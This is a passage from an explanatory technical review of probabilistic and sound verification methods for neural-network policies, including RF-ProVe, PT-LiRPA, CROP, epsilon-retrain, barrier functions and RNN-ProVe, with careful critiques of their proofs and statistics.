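| Dubins Rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

Only RF-ProVe reached the target on Dubins Rejoin, where ε-ProVe had memory problems. The new samples matter a good deal, since without them the error there was 3.43% and the list had 308 boxes. Comparing box counts somewhat favors RF-ProVe, because its boxes may overlap, while the other tools return separate ones.

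The overlap also leaves a gap in the proof. The theorem limits the unsafe share of the whole list to 1 − R, but the proof adds up the boxes as if they didn't overlap. If two boxes of equal size share 90% of their volume, and each is 0.5% unsafe, with all its unsafe inputs outside the shared part, then together they are about 0.9% unsafe. The filter has another weakness, because it skips the new samples if a box already holds enough training examples. Those examples were used in choosing the box, so they are not the independent test that Wilks's result requires. The measured errors still stayed within the limit.

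Marzari states that no formula gives the number of training examples, and that the team chose 20,000 by experiment. With that number, RF-ProVe's coverage theorem guarantees nothing for three or more inputs, for much the same reason as ε-ProVe's. The support for the coverage figures comes from the fresh sample at the end.

### Sampling inside a sound verifier

Marzari developed PT-LiRPA with Ferdinando Cicalese and Alessandro Farinelli and published it in 2025. It instead uses sampling to answer the ordinary yes/no question, and is meant to cover every input, not just a share R of them.

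PT-LiRPA builds on methods like CROWN, which bound a network's output using straight lines. If a ReLU neuron's input can be positive or negative, the lines must enclose the bend at zero, and a wider input range makes the bounds looser. This looseness builds up from layer to layer. PT-LiRPA runs random inputs through the network, records the smallest and largest value at each neuron, and passes these narrower ranges to the usual bounding method.

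Wilks's result would make the bounds valid for a share R of the inputs. To cover all inputs, PT-LiRPA widens each sampled range by a margin calculated using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima. The margin depends on how far apart the most extreme samples are. If the lowest values are close together, the true minimum is probably not far below them.

CROWN could not prove that the output of the toy network in Marzari's thesis stays above −40. PT-LiRPA gives a lower bound of −34.9, which is above that threshold.

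PT-LiRPA can help considerably on larger problems. The team added it to α,β-CROWN and ran both versions on 96 image-classification problems from the verification competitions. Plain α,β-CROWN, which is exact, left eight unsettled within the time limits. With PT-LiRPA, it declared all eight safe, and the total running time fell from about 50 minutes to 14. The test cannot confirm those eight answers, because the exact version gave none to compare them with. On ACAS Xu and another benchmark of small networks, the two versions gave the same numbers of safe and unsafe verdicts, and PT-LiRPA was ten seconds faster on one benchmark and two seconds slower on the other.

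The confidence level of these answers is less clear. Marzari's text gives the loss of confidence as 0.01%, but the table of results lists a confidence of at least 99%, which allows a loss of 1%. Even the 99% is only approximate for any actual sample, because the margins rest on a theorem about the limit as samples grow. In the toy network, the first neuron can reach exactly 7, but its widened range stopped at 6.99. The final bounds were still correct because the straight-line method adds its own slack.

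Two of the experiments are also hard to reconcile. On a digit classifier with layers of 1,024 neurons, PT-LiRPA's bounds were tighter than those of α-CROWN, a refinement of CROWN, only up to a confidence of 99.5% in the margin formula. At higher confidence, the margins grew and the bounds became looser. The formula applies to one neuron at a time, and by the thesis's own calculation, 99% confidence for the whole network would require at least 99.9995% for each neuron. Yet the thesis reports tighter bounds at 99% overall confidence for networks of this kind.

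Marzari acknowledges that the method assumes uniform, independent samples and that no formula gives the sample size needed for a desired precision. The team chose 350,000 samples by experiment. Marzari presents PT-LiRPA as a complement to sound verifiers, for use on problems those verifiers cannot settle.

### Sound methods from the same years

Marzari also kept working on methods that involve no sampling. In *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025) address the complaint that yes/no verdicts give too little information, but they grade violations by severity instead of measuring their volume. The user arranges the network's possible outputs in a hierarchy, and the verifier reports which levels hold.

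Their example is a robot that reads road signs. For a slightly altered image, the verifier computes that the score for "stop" lies between 1 and 3 and the score for "yield" between 2 and 4. Because the ranges overlap, the verifier cannot determine without further cuts which sign the network will report, and an incomplete verifier might return "unknown". But if the user has grouped both signs as safety-critical and every other score is lower, the verifier can already prove that the network will not misclassify the sign as an ordinary one. The robot can then slow down in either case.

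The problem remains NP-hard, though asking a coarser question can reduce the number of cuts needed. The answer is also only as good as the hierarchy, and Marzari and colleagues accept that the hierarchy depends on the analyst's judgement. They tested the idea on a simulated task in which a robot cooperates with a person, and used it to rank attacks on the network by how many levels of the hierarchy each one broke.

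ModelVerification.jl, a toolbox that Marzari wrote with Tianhao Wei, Changliu Liu and others, appeared at the verification conference CAV in 2025. It brings together several sound methods, including the CROWN family, so users need not learn a new program for each type of network. It handles convolutional and residual networks as well as neural ordinary differential equations, which describe a network's computation as a continuous process. Users can inspect the reachable set layer by layer and describe fog and shadow as blends of several images. To list safe and unsafe regions, they can use either exact methods or the sampling approach of ε-ProVe.

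## From unsafe inputs to robot behaviour, 2023 to 2026

A policy's violation rate can differ from its chance of acting unsafely, because a working robot encounters some inputs far more often than others. Marzari and several co-authors have used violation rates and sampled regions to train policies, correct them as they run and assess policies with memory. The results say more about safety the better each method relates the volume of unsafe inputs to how often the robot encounters them.

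### Penalties for unsafe choices

Safe reinforcement learning usually gives the agent a cost of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Near misses therefore go unpenalised, and the agent has to collide many times before it learns where the danger is. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) replaces this cost with an estimated violation rate. Whenever the robot enters the input set of a safety property, the training algorithm draws random inputs from that set, runs the current policy on them and subtracts the share of unsafe choices from the reward. The reward therefore falls if the policy would act unsafely near an obstacle, even if the robot does not hit it.

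Exact verification would be far too slow for this. For ten partly trained policies and three properties, ProVe took 157 seconds on average and gave a mean violation rate of 76.53%. Estimating the rate from 10,000 samples gave 76.17% in 0.06 seconds. The difference is small but too large to be sampling noise when averaged over 30 estimates, so it may come from the way ProVe handles the border between safe and unsafe inputs.

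The team compared this violation penalty with a penalty for each collision and with L-PPO, the constrained method from the colonoscopy study. The simulated robot could drive through obstacles, so one run could include many collisions. In an arena that none of the policies had seen, those trained with the violation penalty reached 7.7 goals with a mean collision cost of 17.9. Those trained with the collision penalty reached 6.4 goals at a cost of 25.5. L-PPO had a similarly low cost, 18.2, but reached only 2.5 goals.

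Policies trained with the violation penalty also did better under exact verification, but less clearly. Summed over the three properties, their violation rates were 8% lower than with the collision penalty when the obstacles stood still and 30% lower when the obstacles moved. The spread between training runs was often larger than these differences.

Hand-written properties cover only the dangers that an engineer thinks of. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) introduces CROP, a method that lets the agent collect its own. After a collision, CROP draws a small box around the preceding input and forbids the action that the robot took there. It merges similar boxes into one that spans them, and it starts a new collection in each episode. In an unseen arena, policies trained this way reached 8.8 goals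 with a mean cost of 1.8, while policies trained on hand-written properties reached 8.2 with a cost of 84.9. A merged box can also contain inputs where the forbidden action is harmless, so breaking such a property is not always dangerous.

Marzari and colleagues also convert violation rates into numbers of collisions. With fixed obstacles, CROP's violation rate at the end of training was 5.87 percentage points lower than the collision penalty's, which they equate with 11,740 fewer collisions. That number is 5.87% of 200,000 sampled inputs. The algorithm only ran the network on these inputs, so it recorded no actual collisions. The measured collision costs are better evidence of how the robot behaves.

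Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues extended this work in a 2025 journal article, and the thesis gives later results on three narrower hand-written properties. With fixed obstacles, exact verification found a mean violation rate of 1.01% for CROP and 2.93% for the collision penalty. Three constrained methods came close to CROP, at 1.08% to 1.14%. The violation penalty depends on the current policy, so the same action in the same situation can earn different rewards during training, which the standard theory does not allow. Adding information about the policy to the network's input fixes this problem, but policies trained that way did worse.

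### Restarting where the policy fails

In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024), Marzari, Priya Donti, Changliu Liu and Enrico Marchesini made the agent practise in risky regions. Training episodes usually start from random states, so an agent may rarely return to the situations it handles badly. With ε-retrain, an episode starts with probability ε in a region where the agent has previously broken a rule, and otherwise from a random state. ε falls during training. The training algorithm TRPO has a theoretical guarantee that its updates do not make the policy worse, and the team proved that this guarantee still holds when the starting points are mixed.

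The team tested the method on two simulated running robots with a speed limit, on a power grid and on robot navigation. It generally gave the best balance between reward and rule-breaking. The thesis, which draws on about 1,800 training runs, reports more mixed results for constrained training. With L-PPO, the share of training steps that broke the constraint fell from 57% to 4% for one running robot and from 33% to zero for the other, but rose from 44% to 59% on the power grid. Exact verification of the navigation policies in three risky regions found lower violation rates with ε-retrain in 10 of 12 comparisons.

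Marzari concedes in the thesis that the guarantees of all these training methods hold "only in expectation", so a trained policy still needs formal verification. A low expected cost is an average over many runs, some of which may still end in a crash. Sampling is fast enough to guide training, but an exact tool does the final check.

### A barrier built from sampled regions

Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, put a control layer between the policy and the motors to correct unsafe actions as they occur. The layer uses a control barrier function h, which is positive inside a safe set and zero on its border. The layer limits how fast h can fall, and this limit shrinks to zero at the border, so the robot cannot leave the safe set.

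In the thesis's example, a point moves along a line at speed u and must stay between −1 and 1. With h = 1 − x², the condition for positive x is u ≤ (1 − x²)/(2x). The point's maximum outward speed is therefore 0.75 at x = 0.5, 0.11 at x = 0.9 and zero at x = 1.

The team built the robot's safe set from collisions recorded during training. They drew a box around the input that preceded each collision, used ε-ProVe to find the unsafe regions inside the box and removed them. While the robot runs, the layer calculates the smallest change to the policy's speed and turning rate that satisfies the barrier condition. It uses both the stored regions and live obstacle readings.

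With the barrier, neither a simulated Turtlebot nor a simulated aquatic drone had a collision in 100 runs. Without it, the same PPO policies had collision rates of 15% and 11%, according to the thesis. On a physical Turtlebot, the barrier cut the collision rate from 24.9% to zero over ten runs and raised the success rate from 72.7% to 100%. But at 99% confidence, the true collision rate per run could still be as high as 4.5% after 100 clean runs, or 37% after ten. Marzari and colleagues compared each policy with and without the whole layer, so the trials do not show how much the sampled regions contributed beyond the live readings.

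In the thesis, Marzari writes that the barrier enforces "provably safe behaviors". Any such proof depends on the stored regions, which came from sampling. Marzari and colleagues call the approach conservative, because labelling a safe region unsafe does no harm. But the paper builds the safe set by removing the regions found to be unsafe, so a mixed box that ε-ProVe could not settle would stay in. "Conservative" would be nearly right if the safe set contained only boxes that ε-ProVe had certified, since at most 0.5% of each could be unsafe at its usual setting.

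The published formulas have problems of their own. The barrier is

h = ‖p − p_obs‖² − d², with d = max(σ, ‖p − p_area‖²),

where p is the robot's position, p_obs the position of a detected obstacle, p_area the centre of an unsafe region and σ a fixed margin. As written, the required clearance d shrinks as the robot approaches an unsafe region, which is the opposite of what a barrier needs. The equations for the Turtlebot also treat turning as sideways movement, which contradicts the paper's own model of how the robot moves. The software may work differently, since the thesis's pseudocode corrects the action whenever the robot comes too close to an unsafe region or an obstacle. At best, "provably safe" means safe if the stored regions, the motion model and the sensors are all correct, and the published argument does not establish even that.

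### Policies with memory

The methods so far assume that a policy's choice depends only on the current input. A recurrent policy also has a hidden state, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step and uses as memory. The same sensor reading can therefore lead to different actions after different histories.

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that exact worst-case verification is "misaligned with the structure of history-dependent decision making". Working out exactly which memories can arise is #P-hard, and a verifier that encloses them in a box includes many that never arise, so a violation found there may be a false alarm. This is a good objection to loose enclosures, but not to asking worst-case questions. The paper defines the basic problem as whether any feasible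 history leads to a violation, which is a sensible question when a robot is next to a wall.

Their tool, RNN-ProVe, estimates the share of feasible memories that lead to an unwanted action:

1. During training, record the robot's situation and the policy's memory.
2. Train a classifier to judge whether a given memory can arise in a given situation.
3. For the situation of interest, draw random memories and keep the ones that the classifier accepts.
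4. Run the policy with each of these and report the share that leads to the unwanted action.

The stated error combines the classifier's error rate on held-out examples, a Hoeffding margin for measuring that rate, and another Hoeffding margin for the final share. Keeping each margin to 2 percentage points at a total confidence of 99.9% requires about 10,400 samples per margin.

The team tested RNN-ProVe on grid worlds where a robot sees only the neighbouring cells. Their baseline was a slower method that computes the volume exactly but relies on the same classifier.

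| Grid | Without classifier | Baseline | Time | RNN-ProVe | Stated error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 23.87% | 1.43% | 216 s | 1.42% | 1.0 points | 0.03 s |
| 8 × 8 | 21.24% | 13.01% | 1,051 s | 13.37% | 1.05 points | 0.02 s |
| 16 × 16 | 4.94% | unfinished | 45 min | 0.79% | 2.61 points | 0.02 s |

Without a classifier, impossible memories inflate the estimates. On the 8 × 8 grid, RNN-ProVe came within 0.4 points of the baseline and was about 50,000 times faster. Because both methods used the same classifier, their agreement does not show that the classifier is right. The classifier can be tested on the 4 × 4 grid, where an exact feasibility check gave 1.44%.

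On the 16 × 16 grid, the stated error puts the true rate between zero and 3.4%, so the result does not rule out a policy with no violations. More samples would not reduce the error much, because 1.64 of its 2.61 percentage points come from the classifier. The estimates for the task where two robots push a box, 1.18% and 1.73%, are also smaller than their stated errors.

A more basic problem is that the theorem behind these errors compares the reported figure with the share of the whole hidden space, by volume, that violating memories occupy, but RNN-ProVe reports a share of the accepted memories. On the 8 × 8 grid, the classifier accepted 110,293 of a million random memories, and 13.37% of those led to a violation. Those violating memories make up about 1.5% of the whole hidden space.

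Dividing by the number of feasible memories would fix the mismatch but make classifier errors matter more. On the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier accepted 12.7% of the random memories. Suppose it wrongly rejected a further 1.64% of the hidden space, all of it feasible and violating. The true violation rate would then be about 12% instead of 0.79%. The held-out error rate may not apply to random memories, because the held-out examples came from the training data.

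Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that very rare violations would require very many samples, and that the tool so far handles only discrete situations and actions. Even a correct estimate would weight a memory that arises once in a million runs the same as one that arises every day.

### How often the robot meets the unsafe inputs

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, give a formula that connects volume with frequency. Let V be the share of all inputs that ε-ProVe has certified, and R the coverage level. Let D be the highest density of the inputs that the robot meets, where a density of 1 everywhere means that it meets all inputs equally often. Then, if the certificate is correct,

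share of time steps with a violation in the certified region ≤ (1 − R) · D · V.

The unsafe part of the certified region has a volume of at most (1 − R) · V, and the robot can visit it at most D times as often as it would if its inputs were spread uniformly. The share of the robot's inputs that fall in this part is therefore at most D · (1 − R) · V. If R is 99.5% and the certified region covers 90% of the inputs, this bound is 0.45% for D = 1 and 45% for D = 100. When D is above about 222, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no protection.

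High densities are normal when there are many inputs. One of the team's policies has 23 inputs, 11 of them lidar readings. If each input stayed within half its range, D would be at least 2^23, or about 8.4 million. A volume certificate then gives no useful limit on how often the robot acts unsafely, unless further evidence shows that its usual inputs avoid the bad regions.

Corsi and colleagues got good results in trials with a policy split into a large pretrained model, which interprets images and instructions, and a small network, which chooses the action. ε-ProVe has to check only the small network, over the full range of signals that the large model can produce, and it certified between 78.9% and 99.4% of the inputs. At run time, a shield replaces unsafe actions only when the input is outside the certified region.

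The shielded policies had no violations in simulation, though one policy's success rate fell from 80.1% to 68.2%. A physical robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without it. For the physical robot, the team used only 100 samples per box and reported 97.6% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. Wilks's formula gives only 39% confidence for a single box.

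*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) samples whole simulated runs instead of single inputs. Each run begins from a state drawn uniformly at random from a chosen region, and some tests add random disturbances. A run fails if the robot breaks a safety limit at any step. If no run fails, the method certifies with 99% confidence that at most 1% of such runs would fail. This requires 459 runs without a failure, by the same arithmetic as Wilks's formula. Sampling whole runs gives more weight to inputs that the robot meets often.

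When a run fails, the method adds it to the training set, retrains the policy and starts a new check. Repeated checks give unsafe policies several chances to pass by luck, so the 99% is fully justified only for a fresh check of the finished policy. The team's policies for a cart balancing a pole and for a quadrotor passed, from starting regions respectively 6 and 224 times as large as those certified using control theory. Four kinds of policy trained with standard reinforcement learning all failed, with violations in 2.6% to 54% of runs.

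A certificate for whole runs still depends on the simulator and on how often the robot really starts from each state. Two quadrotor policies that had passed on the smaller starting region later failed a flight course in a more detailed simulator. The certificate also does not show which inputs cause failures. ε-ProVe can locate those inputs from the network alone, without a simulator.

### The challenges listed in the thesis

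Marzari ends the thesis with four open challenges, one of which is scale. Even probabilistic methods may need too many samples when a problem has many inputs. Marzari suggests looking to PAC learning, the theory of how many examples a learner needs to be probably approximately correct. The number of samples needed to estimate a single violation rate does not depend on the number of inputs, so this challenge mainly concerns methods that list regions.

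Another goal is to verify policies with memory, including recurrent networks and transformers. RNN-ProVe is a first attempt for recurrent networks, but Marzari describes the verification of transformers as almost unexplored.

The remaining two involve counterfactual explanations, which identify a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Marzari wants to apply them to policies that make a series of decisions, and to back them with probabilistic guarantees. For example, an operator might learn with 99% confidence that a power-grid controller would have used stored energy if demand had been 5% higher. Marzari does not list the problem of estimating how often a robot encounters its unsafe inputs.
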